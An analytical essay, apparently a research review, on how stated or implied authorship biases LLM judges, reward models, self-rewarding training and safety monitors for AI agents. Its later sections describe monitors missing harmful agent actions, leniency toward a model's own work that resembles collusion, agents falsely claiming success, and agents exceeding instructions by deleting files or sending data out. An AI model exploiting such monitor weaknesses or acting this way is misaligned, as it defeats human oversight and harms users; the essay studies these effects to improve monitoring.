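The likelihood ratio is how much more often right answers show the observed feature than wrong ones do. Suppose source A is right 90% of the time and source B 60%, so the odds that an answer is right are 9 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B. The judge runs a quick check that 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones pass, which gives a passing answer a likelihood ratio of 2. If an answer passes, the odds become 18 to 1 for A and 3 to 1 for B. A thorough check might pass 99% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, a ratio of 99.

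| | Before any check | Passes the quick check | Passes the thorough check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 90% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Source B | 60% | 75% | 99.3% |
| Gap due to the source | 30 points | 20 points | 0.6 points |

The more the content reveals, the less the source should matter. If a feature appears only in wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is zero, and so are the final odds that the answer is right, whatever the source's record. A lipogram that uses forbidden letters nine times has broken its rule whether Queneau or GPT-4 wrote it, so a judge that has counted the letters doesn't need the label to decide whether the rule was broken.

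When two texts seem equally good, a *b* of 0.72 amounts to giving the one labelled as human a 67% chance of being better. By the same reasoning, this literary label effect would be justified if human texts won about two-thirds of such comparisons. But without labels, the models split almost evenly and people slightly preferred GPT-4's texts. By the judges' own blind verdicts, Queneau's name poorly predicted which text in these pairs better matched the style, though a judge might reasonably have expected more from him before reading.

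In Sun and colleagues' study, the models penalized health answers labeled as AI, even though they trusted the content of GPT-4o's answers more than that of the professionals' answers. This doesn't prove that the penalty was a mistake, because the answers they trusted more may not have been more accurate.

Even when the source is good evidence, a model may give it the wrong weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's confidence should fall to 63%. If it overreacted by Gemma's average factor of 2.6, its confidence would fall to about 37% and it would change its answer. Gemma was right to respond more to advisers with higher stated accuracy, but on average it responded too strongly.

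Loi defends the use of source information on similar grounds. He argues that a judge should ignore who wrote a proof, because it can inspect the proof itself, but should consider who made a claim that it has to take on trust. For example, an organisation that argues against its own interests may deserve extra credit because it has something to lose by doing so. Loi objects when models mix up separate questions. In one informal test, Claude Sonnet 4 lowered its score for an argument's strength because the position seemed out of character for the politician named as its source. That mismatch is a reason to doubt the attribution, but it doesn't affect the strength of the argument.

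### When an AI has different duties

Moral judgments need the same separation. If an employee and an AI agent forward the same confidential file to the same outsider, the damage to the company is the same, and evaluators should rate the harm equally. But the two may differ in what they were allowed to do, what they intended and whether anyone can hold them to account.

In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an agent is morally responsible only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options and has control over which one it takes. Dai argues that AI systems fail this standard, particularly on control, and that people should demand accountability from the political process that produced the system. An evaluator that accepted this view could reasonably blame the AI agent less than the employee and blame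 the developer or the company that deployed it more.

The argument from control is weaker for an agent that can choose whether to send an email than for a model that only writes text. And even if an AI can't deserve blame, its action can still break a rule. Dai's argument may justify a lower score for blame, but not for risk.

Developers also set some rules for AI that are stricter than the ordinary rules for people. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as saying you love a gift you dislike, which many people think is fine. Anthropic also tells Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, and admits that this can depart from what an exemplary professional would do. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could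 do serious harm, and society has no established way of handling such reports from an AI.

Under these norms, an employee who reports fraud to a regulator may deserve praise, while a Claude agent that does the same without permission has broken a rule. An evaluator that scored the two acts differently would be applying the norms correctly, but that doesn't settle whether the norms are right. If fraud continues because an agent stayed silent, the victims lose just as much as they would if an employee had stayed silent.

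The strongest argument for judging identical harm identically is that victims have little reason to care what kind of agent harmed them. A lower standard for AI could also let companies avoid blame by handing harmful tasks to software. A stricter standard could do harm too, if it stops an AI from preventing harm that a person in its place would be expected to prevent. But the principle of identical judgment works best for harm. If evaluators applied it to every verdict, they would also have to ignore permission and intent, which nobody does when judging two people.

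An experiment could help show whether a label changes moral verdicts for a good reason or because of a general prejudice, since different duties should change only some verdicts. An evaluator following Anthropic's norms should be harsher on an AI than on a person for a white lie or an unauthorised report to a regulator. It should treat them alike for leaking a file if the account says both knew they didn't have permission. If it adds the same penalty to every act by an AI, the norms can't explain the penalty.

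## Reward models and training on AI feedback

Developers rarely specify who wrote the response a reward model is scoring. The model can still infer an author, because the layout of the conversation implies one and the writing style may suggest one. Whether this distorts training depends largely on whether all the responses being compared carry the same cue.

### How authorship reaches a reward model

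A scalar reward model, the standard kind that returns one number, typically receives the response in the assistant's turn. This position implies that an AI wrote the response, even if a person did.

No one seems to have isolated the effect of that position, but the text around an item can change its score a great deal. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes re-scoring test items with a new template that added an instruction suited to the task. Five reward models' scores on one test rose from 0.42–0.59 to 0.69–0.79. One model's scores for anti-stereotypical text changed sign. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that swapping the answer formats of a good and a bad maths solution lowered the reward for the good one and raised it for the bad one. Moving a response from the assistant's turn to the user's would change the text around it as well as its implied author, so either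 could affect the score.

The prompts for generative reward models, which write out their verdicts, usually state who wrote the responses being judged. Those in *RM-R1* (2025), *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) and *RM-OPD* (2026) all ask the model to compare responses from "two AI Chatbots". *J1* (2025) has a version that scores one response at a time, and its prompt attributes the response to "an AI assistant". Changing those words would be a simple way to test whether the attribution affects the verdicts.

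Style is a less reliable cue. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) found that a small reward model scored GPT-4's stories above human ones so consistently that its score alone identified the AI text with an AUROC of 0.93. The paper suggests that training a language model to earn high reward leads it to write text that scores higher than human writing. But *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward models on another collection of texts, with weaker results for some of them. An older model reached only 0.70 to 0.73 on the main tasks, and two newer ones stayed between 0.45 and 0.51, which is close to guessing.

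In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could pick which of four stories people preferred. The models did worse when the preferred story was by a human and the others were by LLMs than when LLMs had written all four. Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models favour AI stories. The models could also have done worse because the human stories were harder to judge, and the test did not check for this by including cases where people preferred an AI story to a human one.

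A reward model can learn to prefer either AI text or human text, depending on the training pairs. Lee and colleagues wanted a detector, so they trained their model further to score AI text above human text. Xia and colleagues built about 30,000 pairs in which the human story was the winner and an LLM's altered version was the loser. They had noticed that a reward model learned quickly but performed poorly when human stories were paired directly with LLM stories, and they attributed this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of story.

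### When a penalty on AI text cancels

The standard preference formula for reward models is the Bradley-Terry model, P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂). The logistic function σ turns the difference in rewards into a probability.

If a reward model subtracts a constant *c* from everything it takes to be AI-written, and both responses are AI-written, then

(r₁ − *c*) − (r₂ − *c*) = r₁ − r₂,

and the preference stays the same. The training loss, −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), depends on the same difference. A reward model trained only on pairs of AI responses could therefore have any constant penalty without its developers noticing.

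The penalty also cancels when the rewards train another model. Developers usually maximise reward while keeping the new model close to a reference model π_ref, with a parameter β for how close. The best possible result is

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) adds up the numerator over all possible responses. Subtracting *c* from every reward multiplies both the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by e^(−*c*/β), so the trained model would be exactly the same.

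The penalty doesn't cancel if only one response carries it or if it varies. The choices prompted LLM judges made in Haverals and Martin's test with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" imply a realistic penalty *c* of about 0.47, which includes any bonus for the human label. Reward models may differ from these judges. In the table, response 1 is slightly better, with a reward of 2.0 against 1.5.

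| Comparison | Rewards after the penalty | Chance that response 1 wins |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.0 and 1.5 | 62% |
| Both AI, each loses 0.47 | 1.53 and 1.03 | 62% |
| Response 1 AI, response 2 human | 1.53 and 1.5 | 51% |
| Both AI, the better loses 0.8 and the worse 0.2 | 1.2 and 1.3 | 48% |
| Both AI, the better loses 0.2 and the worse 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.7 | 75% |

The fourth row matters most for current practice because reward models mostly compare AI responses with each other. If the penalty is larger for better work, it can reverse the preference even though both responses have the same author.

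A fixed cut-off can also restore the penalty's effect. Suppose a developer keeps only responses with a reward of at least 1.8 for the next round of training. Response 1 passes with a reward of 2.0 but fails if the penalty lowers it to 1.53. Any system that scores responses one at a time, as one version of *J1* does, and compares the scores with a cut-off faces this risk. The risk arises only if the developer set the cut-off using responses with a different label or none, because a cut-off set using AI-labelled responses already includes the penalty.

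### Identity prefixes and the missing test

No published study seems to have given a reward model the same response labeled once as a human's and once as an AI's. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested the effect of putting short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of responses. Its main example was a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on pairs of Reddit comments giving legal advice, with upvotes showing which comment people preferred. The reward model agreed with people on 79% of pairs.

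When both responses were the same except for the prefix, the model chose "I am a woman." over no prefix 98.8% of the time. The prefix also affected choices between different responses. Adding it only to the comment people had rejected lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding it only to the preferred comment raised accuracy by 9. Adding it to both changed accuracy by just 0.1 points, about what the cancellation argument predicts. (This model read both responses together, so the algebra above doesn't guarantee that result.)

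These prefixes also imply a human author, and their effect depended on who wrote the training data. Reward models trained on human-written Reddit comments preferred responses with a gender prefix to those without one. Models trained on an Anthropic dataset of AI-written replies preferred responses without a prefix, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human-sounding introduction looked unnatural there. Reward models may therefore favour whatever kind of author is normal in their training data. This is only weak evidence about human and AI labels, because the prefixes also state a gender or race and the two datasets differ in many other ways.

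A label inside the response is a further problem because the model in training controls that text. Training against the legal advice reward model would strongly reward opening with "I am a woman," whether or not this made sense. Kumar and colleagues did not run that training, but they found a partial remedy in retraining the reward model on three copies of each pair with random prefixes. This made its accuracy much less sensitive to the prefixes, with little loss in ordinary performance. Training with gender prefixes also helped with racial ones.

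The missing test could reuse much of this design. It would need a few hundred prompts, each with two human and two AI responses that experts had rated without knowing the authors. Some prompts should have answers that a program can check. Each response would appear with a human label, an AI label, a meaningless tag of similar length and no label. For generative models, the researchers would change the "two AI Chatbots" wording to match. The main measure would be

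Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y* labelled "AI") − *r*(*x*, *y* labelled "human").

The average of Δ would show how much AI responses lose in comparisons with human ones. The spread of Δ among responses to the same prompt would show how much the label changes their ranking when all are AI-written. Its correlation with the experts' ratings would show whether good or bad work is penalized more. Scalar Bradley-Terry rewards are already in log-odds, so Δ could be compared directly with the 0.47 for LLM judges.

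Some of the AI responses should come from the model that the rewards will train. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports an experiment with 17 reward models in which those with high benchmark scores often failed to produce a better trained model when they had a different starting point from the model in training. A test that uses only fixed responses from other sources might similarly miss an effect of the label. The full test would train copies of one small model on the rewards from each condition and compare the trained copies. Many reward models are small and free to download, so scoring the responses would cost little.

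### A model that revises its own work

In self-refinement, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, with no change to its weights. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six LLMs do this, mainly on translations into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo. A model kept a revision only if its own score for the new version was higher. They measured

self-bias = average of (the model's score − the true score),

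on a scale from −25 for a very poor translation to 0 for a perfect one. This is overestimation of one's own work, which isn't quite the same as self-preference, since the model might overestimate everyone's.

A graduate student supplied the true scores for three models' Yoruba translations, 50 from before the first revision and 50 from after the tenth. GPT-4's overestimate rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student found no measurable improvement in the translations, though an automatic measure suggested they had become more fluent.

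Xu and colleagues also had three open-weight models pick the best of several translations using their own scores, as a first step towards training on the chosen translations. Llama 2 7B overestimated the quality of a single translation by 8.8 points, and of the one it scored highest out of 32 by 20.9 points.

Much of this growth would happen even if the model didn't favor its own work. When a judge makes random errors, the item with the highest score is likely to be one it overrated. If 32 translations are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score will be about 6 points too high on average, compared with 3 points for the best of four. Selection can't explain the 8.8 points for a single translation, but general leniency towards Yoruba translations could.

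A smaller test, in which the models paraphrased another system's translations, gives better evidence that models prefer their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations too low. Their paraphrases were worse, but both models judged them to be improvements.

When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini error reports from a separate model that could see a correct translation, the three models fixed many of the errors and their translations improved from round to round. The reports located and classified the errors but did not correct them.

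### Training on the model's own verdicts

Self-rewarding training updates a model's weights using the model's own judgments. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites *Pride and Prejudice* as showing that such training amplifies self-bias, but in that paper Xu and colleagues only selected translations and never trained on them. Later studies did train models this way.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with everything else the same, the acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

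Accuracy was so low because Zhou stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, to leave plenty of errors for the training to exploit. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so the danger is greatest on tasks that a model mostly fails. When the model could write out its reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap was only 9 points.

Judges from other companies also accepted more of the Qwen model's wrong answers after the training. Gemma 3 12B accepted 92%, up from 76%, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57%, up from 48%. Self-preference is therefore not the main cause, and the training produced mistakes that look right to language models in general.

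Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the harm done by wrong verdicts from the harm done by a judge that changes during training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions and used GPT-5 as the standard for both its answers and its verdicts. The model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 85% of the time, and three rounds of training raised answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%, so training a model on its own verdicts can work when those verdicts are reliable.

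The researchers then reversed some correct verdicts at random, which lowered agreement to 72%. After the first round, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the model kept judging its own answers, but by only 0.1 points when an unchanged early copy judged them. Most of the later decline happened because the judge got worse along with the answers. GPT-5 is also an AI evaluator, so these figures would not reveal any blind spots it shares with Llama.

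None of these studies changed an author label. A constant bonus for a model's own work would probably do little harm in this kind of training, because all the candidates come from the same model and the bonus cancels out, as a constant penalty does. Uneven leniency would not cancel out, and Khullar and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised its ratings of its own failing patches more than those of its working ones. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to worry about extra leniency toward failing work. In its arithmetic experiments, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones when the total reward error was held constant.

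Using several models to set the reward worked for Tan and colleagues but not for Zhou. Tan and colleagues' group of models did 6.2% better than the best single-model method and came within 3.6% of training with known correct answers. In Zhou's study, three judges from different companies unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. The likely reason for the difference is that Zhou's judges all read the proposed answer before deciding, whereas Tan and colleagues' models each solved the problem separately, and an answer earned more reward if more of them reached it. Independence also helped in Zhou's study, where making the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%.

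## What label effects would do to AI monitors, and how to reduce them

A monitor gives a risk score to each action an agent wants to take. Software compares the score with a cut-off, then allows the action, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent now uses a monitor by default for individual and team subscribers. That monitor answers yes or no rather than giving a score, so its instructions in effect set the cut-off, and they tell the first pass to err towards blocking.

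### A one-point change in risk scores

Suppose a monitor scores risk from 0 to 10. Harmful actions average 7 and benign ones 3, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a bell-shaped spread, and the software stops anything that scores 6 or more. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*, then

share of harmful actions caught = Φ((harmful mean − cut-off) / 1.5)

AUROC = Φ((harmful mean − benign mean) / (1.5 × √2)).

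The table shows what happens when an author label moves some or all of the scores by one point.

| Effect of the label | Cut-off | Harmful actions caught | Benign actions stopped | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 75% | 2.3% | 0.97 |
| All scores drop by 1 | 6 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.97 |
| All scores drop by 1 | 5 | 75% | 2.3% | 0.97 |
| Only harmful scores drop by 1 | 6 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.92 |
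| Only harmful scores drop by 1 | 5 | 75% | 9.1% | 0.92 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 6 | 91% | 9.1% | 0.97 |

If every score drops, the monitor detects a third fewer harmful actions, but moving the cut-off to 5 fully restores its original performance. If only the scores of harmful actions drop, they overlap more with the scores of benign actions. A cut-off of 5 then brings detection back to 75%, but the monitor stops four times as many benign actions as before, and no cut-off returns both figures to their original levels.

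A one-point drop is larger than studies of stated authors suggest. A drop of 0.2 points, close to the filename effects that Popov measured for writing quality, would lower detection in this example from 75% to 70%. Khullar and colleagues typically found differences of up to half a point in risk ratings between stated authors, and a half-point drop would lower detection to 63%. No one seems to have published a figure for how much a monitor's ratings change when it is told that an AI acted rather than a person.

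### Missed harm and extra reviews

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and a person reviews everything the monitor stops. Without a label effect, the monitor catches seven or eight of the ten and stops 227 benign actions. If the monitor is one point more lenient towards AI agents, it misses two or three more harmful actions, and the person reviews 189 fewer benign ones. If it is one point harsher, it catches one or two more harmful actions, and the person reviews 684 more benign ones.

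The leniency would be worthwhile only if missing a harmful action were less bad than doing about 76 reviews, and the harshness only if it were worse than doing about 420. Developers should decide deliberately how to trade missed harmful actions against reviews, because a label effect they haven't noticed will change the trade-off they chose.

Extra alarms can also make each review less careful. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which one permission prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the monitor stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and the testers were not working on their own code. They also saw mostly harmless prompts, whereas a reviewer who sees only what a monitor has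 stopped has more reason to pay attention. But a harsh monitor also stops many harmless actions, which makes the reviewer's work more like the testers'.

A harsh monitor does less harm if most of its alarms never reach a person. In Claude Code, a blocked agent gets the reason and can try a safer route, and the system alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic therefore counts a typical false alarm as one retry. False alarms alone would bring a session to twenty blocks after about 880 checked actions if the false alarm rate were 2.3%, and after about 220 if it were 9.1%.

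### Tests that use the wrong author

A label effect that moves every score equally does no harm if the developer sets the cut-off using actions with the same label as the live ones. But suppose a developer chooses the cut-off of 6 using real cases in which employees leaked files, and the monitor catches 75% of them. If the monitor is a point more lenient towards AI agents, it will catch only 50% of their leaks, and repeating the test on the employee cases will still give 75%.

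Examples borrowed from another AI can mislead too. Khullar and colleagues' AUROC figures for ratings in the monitor's own turn, 0.99 for another model's patches and 0.89 for its own, are easier to interpret as detection rates. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that rejects 5% of working patches would catch 95% of failing ones in the first case and 54% in the second. A developer who had tested only borrowed patches would expect to miss one faulty patch in twenty, but would miss nearly half. (The two figures may come from different monitors, so the true gap could be smaller.)

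A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on the examples used to test it. Anthropic reports that its monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, but 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so the use of synthetic rather than real examples may explain only part of the difference. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

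### Leniency that resembles collusion

Some oversight plans use one copy of a model to monitor another. If the two copies colluded, the monitor would report harmful examples that look like a test and approve harmful actions it believes come from the other copy. A monitor with self-attribution bias would produce similar results without any plan or shared goal. It would do well on planted examples, which usually come from a person or another model, and badly on live actions taken by its own model.

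A developer who finds this pattern can have the monitor rate the same actions in a fresh conversation. If the leniency disappears, the layout probably caused it. Khullar and colleagues describe the failures they found as relatively easy to avoid by using a fresh conversation. A monitor that was trying to protect its copy might recognise the copy's work there and approve it again, or it might suspect a test and report the action. A normal score in a fresh conversation is therefore good evidence that the bias is gone, but weaker evidence about the monitor's intentions.

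### A fresh conversation

Moving the action to a fresh conversation, as in Khullar and colleagues' baseline layout, is the best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias. It takes more computation because the model has to process the material again, while a follow-up question in the agent's conversation can reuse earlier computation. The benefit may also be smaller for other work. In Song's test, a fresh review had no clear advantage over a single review in the same conversation.

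Developers also have to decide what to copy into the new conversation. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching agents that overstepped. Showing it only the tool calls gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore showed it only the tool calls and the user's messages, which also removes most of the agent's prose style.

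A fresh conversation changes only the implied source. If the transcript still says that "an AI agent" sent the file, any effect of those words remains.

### Hiding the source

Even with the author's name removed, a model can score its own writing differently from other models' writing. In Popov's second study, three models scored texts that they and their rivals had written, all out of 10 and under a neutral filename. After he adjusted for how strict each judge was and how well each model wrote, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own texts 0.34 points higher than expected, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 points higher, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower.

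When the filename carried the judge's own name instead of a rival's, GPT-6.1 Sol scored those texts only 0.02 points higher and Gemini 4 Argon only 0.16 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores did not reliably change. Hiding the name would therefore have removed the smaller part of each bias. Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference in blind scores, but their material had no writing style to recognise. They leave open whether withholding the source works in other settings.

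Removing labels from a monitor's input could shift its scores and wouldn't necessarily make them neutral, so the developer should choose the cut-off again afterwards. Popov's judges, for example, tended to give documents with a person's name higher scores than documents without a name.

### Swapped labels and averages

Another option is to score each action twice and take the mean:

averaged score = ½ × (score labelled "AI" + score labelled "human").

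Averaging the monitor's scores under the AI label and the human label gives a result that doesn't depend on which label the prompt would normally have used. But it doubles the number of calls and does nothing about the effects of writing style or an action's place in the conversation. One of the two labels is also false. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission, and the monitor gives the deletion an 8 under the AI label but a 3 under the human label, on the assumption that the person owned the files. The average of 5.5 is below the cut-off of 6, so the deletion goes ahead. No one seems to have tested this method on a monitor.

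Popov suggests averaging the scores of several models, which can offset biases in opposite directions but can't remove a bias the models share. On the four documents he wrote himself, AI names changed the three judges' scores by −0.09, +0.12 and −0.20 points, compared with a human name or a neutral filename. The average is −0.06, so the biases partly cancel. On the 90 AI-written texts, all three judges marked down texts with AI names by similar amounts, so averaging would barely help.

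A developer could instead measure a monitor's average label effect and subtract it from every score. This would remove only the part of the effect that is the same for all items. Popov estimates that this part makes up 64% of the label-related variance for GPT-6.1 Sol and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon on the AI-written texts, but only 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A fixed correction would therefore leave most of Claude's label-related variance in place.

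### Synonyms and paraphrases

Rewording a text can make its author harder to recognise. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with five open-weight models on reading comprehension questions. Each model judged its own answer and explanation against another model's, and they looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. A separate model then replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms.

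After this small change, the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often. To test whether the synonyms had made the explanations worse, Mahbub and Feng also showed the edited answers to judges that had not written them. Those judges changed their preferences much less. In a separate check of 500 examples, people rated the original and edited versions as equally good.

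A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. When the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both were in its own style, it recognised its own answer more often and was more likely to prefer that answer when the answer was wrong. Mahbub and Feng think the judge picked the answer it agreed with once the difference in style was gone. Rewording can't fix that, because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct.

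The test may also overstate how much self-preference there was to remove. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated this set-up with three models, using another model's wrong answers as the baseline. Llama 4 Scout favoured its own answers by 6.5 percentage points, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B favoured the other model's by 7.6 and 6.5 points. Much of the original effect therefore probably came from difficulty in judging the answers.

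The most relevant result for monitors comes from a coding test. Mahbub and Feng rewrote programs by two Llama models in a different style and checked that they still passed the same tests. The models then recognised their own programs less often and judged them more accurately. But a monitor often has to check a command that deletes files or sends data. A small edit can change what such a command does, and no set of tests will reveal the change. Developers could safely reword an agent's description of its work, but the monitor should see the exact command.

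### A monitor from another company

Using a different model as the monitor should reduce self-attribution bias, which was strongest when models rated their own work. But a different model can still react to the words "AI agent". It may also share the first model's blind spots, as judges from three other companies did in Zhou's self-rewarding experiment. And a developer may not want to send confidential transcripts to a rival.

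A new monitor needs its own cut-off, because models can differ greatly in how strictly they apply the same standard. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) had twelve models check their own work for unjustified inferences about a user, then compared the results with an outside judge's. Qwen3-8B reported 13.0%, the lowest rate of the twelve, but the judge found 48.7%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 reported 58.2%, and the judge found 43.1%. The paper suggests some models readily call an inference unjustified while others accept nearly everything. The overall pattern is uncertain with only twelve models, but those two gaps are large.

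Developers may not need a language model to detect some failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed to have finished a task when records showed they had failed. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best LLM judge. These classifiers don't generate text, so they can't favour their own writing. They could still learn to react to an author's name if it appeared in their training data. They also need training examples from similar tasks.

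### Instructions to be fair and more reasoning

Little evidence suggests that telling a monitor to be fair reduces the bias. Khullar and colleagues tried phrases such as "judge this fairly" in the baseline layout and saw only minor changes. They don't report whether these phrases reduce the bias when the action is in the monitor's own turn, which would be the more useful test.

Warnings about a particular bias have done better. Yin and colleagues tested them on three models and seven biases, and the warnings improved 13 of the 21 results and worsened 7. One of the biases was a preference for wrong answers that cite invented authorities. A warning about it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4 26B's from 51.0% to 74.8%.

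Asking the judge to review its first verdict for the named bias improved 20 of the 21 results, but for invented authorities this worked less well than warning the judge in advance. Claude corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes on review, compared with 62 when warned. It often noticed that a citation was fake but still declared its verdict unbiased. When Claude was asked to review its verdicts only for bias in general, its accuracy rose from 78.8% to just 80.8%.

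None of the seven biases involved an author label. The closest evidence comes from the résumé study, where an instruction to ignore the author reduced the preference for LLM-written summaries, but much of it remained. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so a developer may as well try one, but shouldn't rely on it without testing it.

More reasoning did not consistently help in Khullar and colleagues' study either. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

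Reasoning can also change the balance between errors, as it does in Anthropic's two-stage monitor. The quick first pass stops 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of the real harmful ones. After the second pass, which reasons in writing, the monitor stops only 0.4% of benign actions but misses 17% of the real harmful ones. The second pass can only release actions that the first has stopped, so any extra leniency towards some authors in the second pass would make the monitor miss more harmful actions.

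### When the monitor needs to know who acted

Hiding the source can remove information the monitor needs about what the user permitted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Removing information about who asked for what would probably make these errors more common.

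A developer could have the monitor model assess damage and authorisation in separate calls. In the first, the model would rate the possible damage from the exact command and its destination, without information about who acted. In the second, it would use information about who acted and who gave the instructions to decide whether the action was authorised. The software would block an action if the possible damage was serious and the action was not authorised. An author label could then affect the authorisation decision, where it may be relevant, but not the damage rating. This arrangement still needs testing, and some damage is hard to rate without knowing who owns the files.

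### An audit a developer could run

An audit should start with actions by the agent that the monitor will watch, presented with the same layout and instructions as in live use. People who don't know who performed each action should decide whether it is harmful, using its results where possible. The developer then changes one feature at a time.

| Feature | Versions | What a difference would show |
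|---|---|---|
| Stated source | No source, "an employee", "an AI agent", a meaningless tag | A label effect, and which label causes it |
| Stated AI author | "You", "another AI system" | Leniency towards work labelled as the monitor's own |
| Implied source | A user's message, a tool's output, the monitor's own earlier turn | Self-attribution bias |
| Actual source | The monitor's model, another model, a person | Whether borrowed examples predict live performance |
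| Permission | Given, refused, not mentioned | Whether the monitor is inferring missing facts |

Testing every combination would take 162 versions of each action, which is more than most developers need. It is still worth combining permission with the human and AI labels, because a gap between judgments of the two labels is more likely to be bias if it remains when the account rules out permission.

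The developer should report the average change in score separately for harmful and benign actions, since the two can change by different amounts. AUROC would show whether the ranking got worse, and the detection and false-alarm rates at the live cut-off would show the effect in use. Counting how many actions cross the cut-off in each direction would also help, because verdicts can flip even when the average change is small. If people review the alarms, the most practical figure is the number of harmful actions they find per 100 reviews.

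A test of self-attribution also needs a control for actions that are simply hard to judge. The developer can match the monitor's own harmful actions with similar ones by another model and calculate

excess leniency = (fresh score − own-turn score for its own actions) − (fresh score − own-turn score for the other model's actions).

If the monitor's own actions drop from 7 to 5 when they move into its own turn and the other model's drop from 7 to 6.5, the excess is 1.5 points. A similar control accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

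To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the audit needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (σ / Δ)²

actions, where σ is the standard deviation of the change from one action to the next. If σ is 1.5, detecting a change of half a point takes 71 actions and detecting 0.2 points takes 442. The developer needs that many harmful actions and as many benign ones to measure the two changes separately.

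Scoring many actions a few times each is much more informative than scoring a few actions many times. Popov's first study had 152 scores for each document and label but only four documents, and its 95% interval for the share of Claude's label effect common to all documents ran from 10% to 88%. The second study used 90 texts with 12 scores each, and the interval narrowed to between 13% and 26%. Its 25,920 scores cost $47.66. An audit would cost more per verdict because agent transcripts are much longer than Popov's essays, but the main expense would probably be collecting and checking several hundred real harmful actions.

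The developer should decide before the audit how large a change is acceptable, based on the consequences of missed harm and extra reviews. The developer should also repeat the audit whenever the model, the prompt or the surrounding software changes, since even the way Popov delivered a filename changed its effect.
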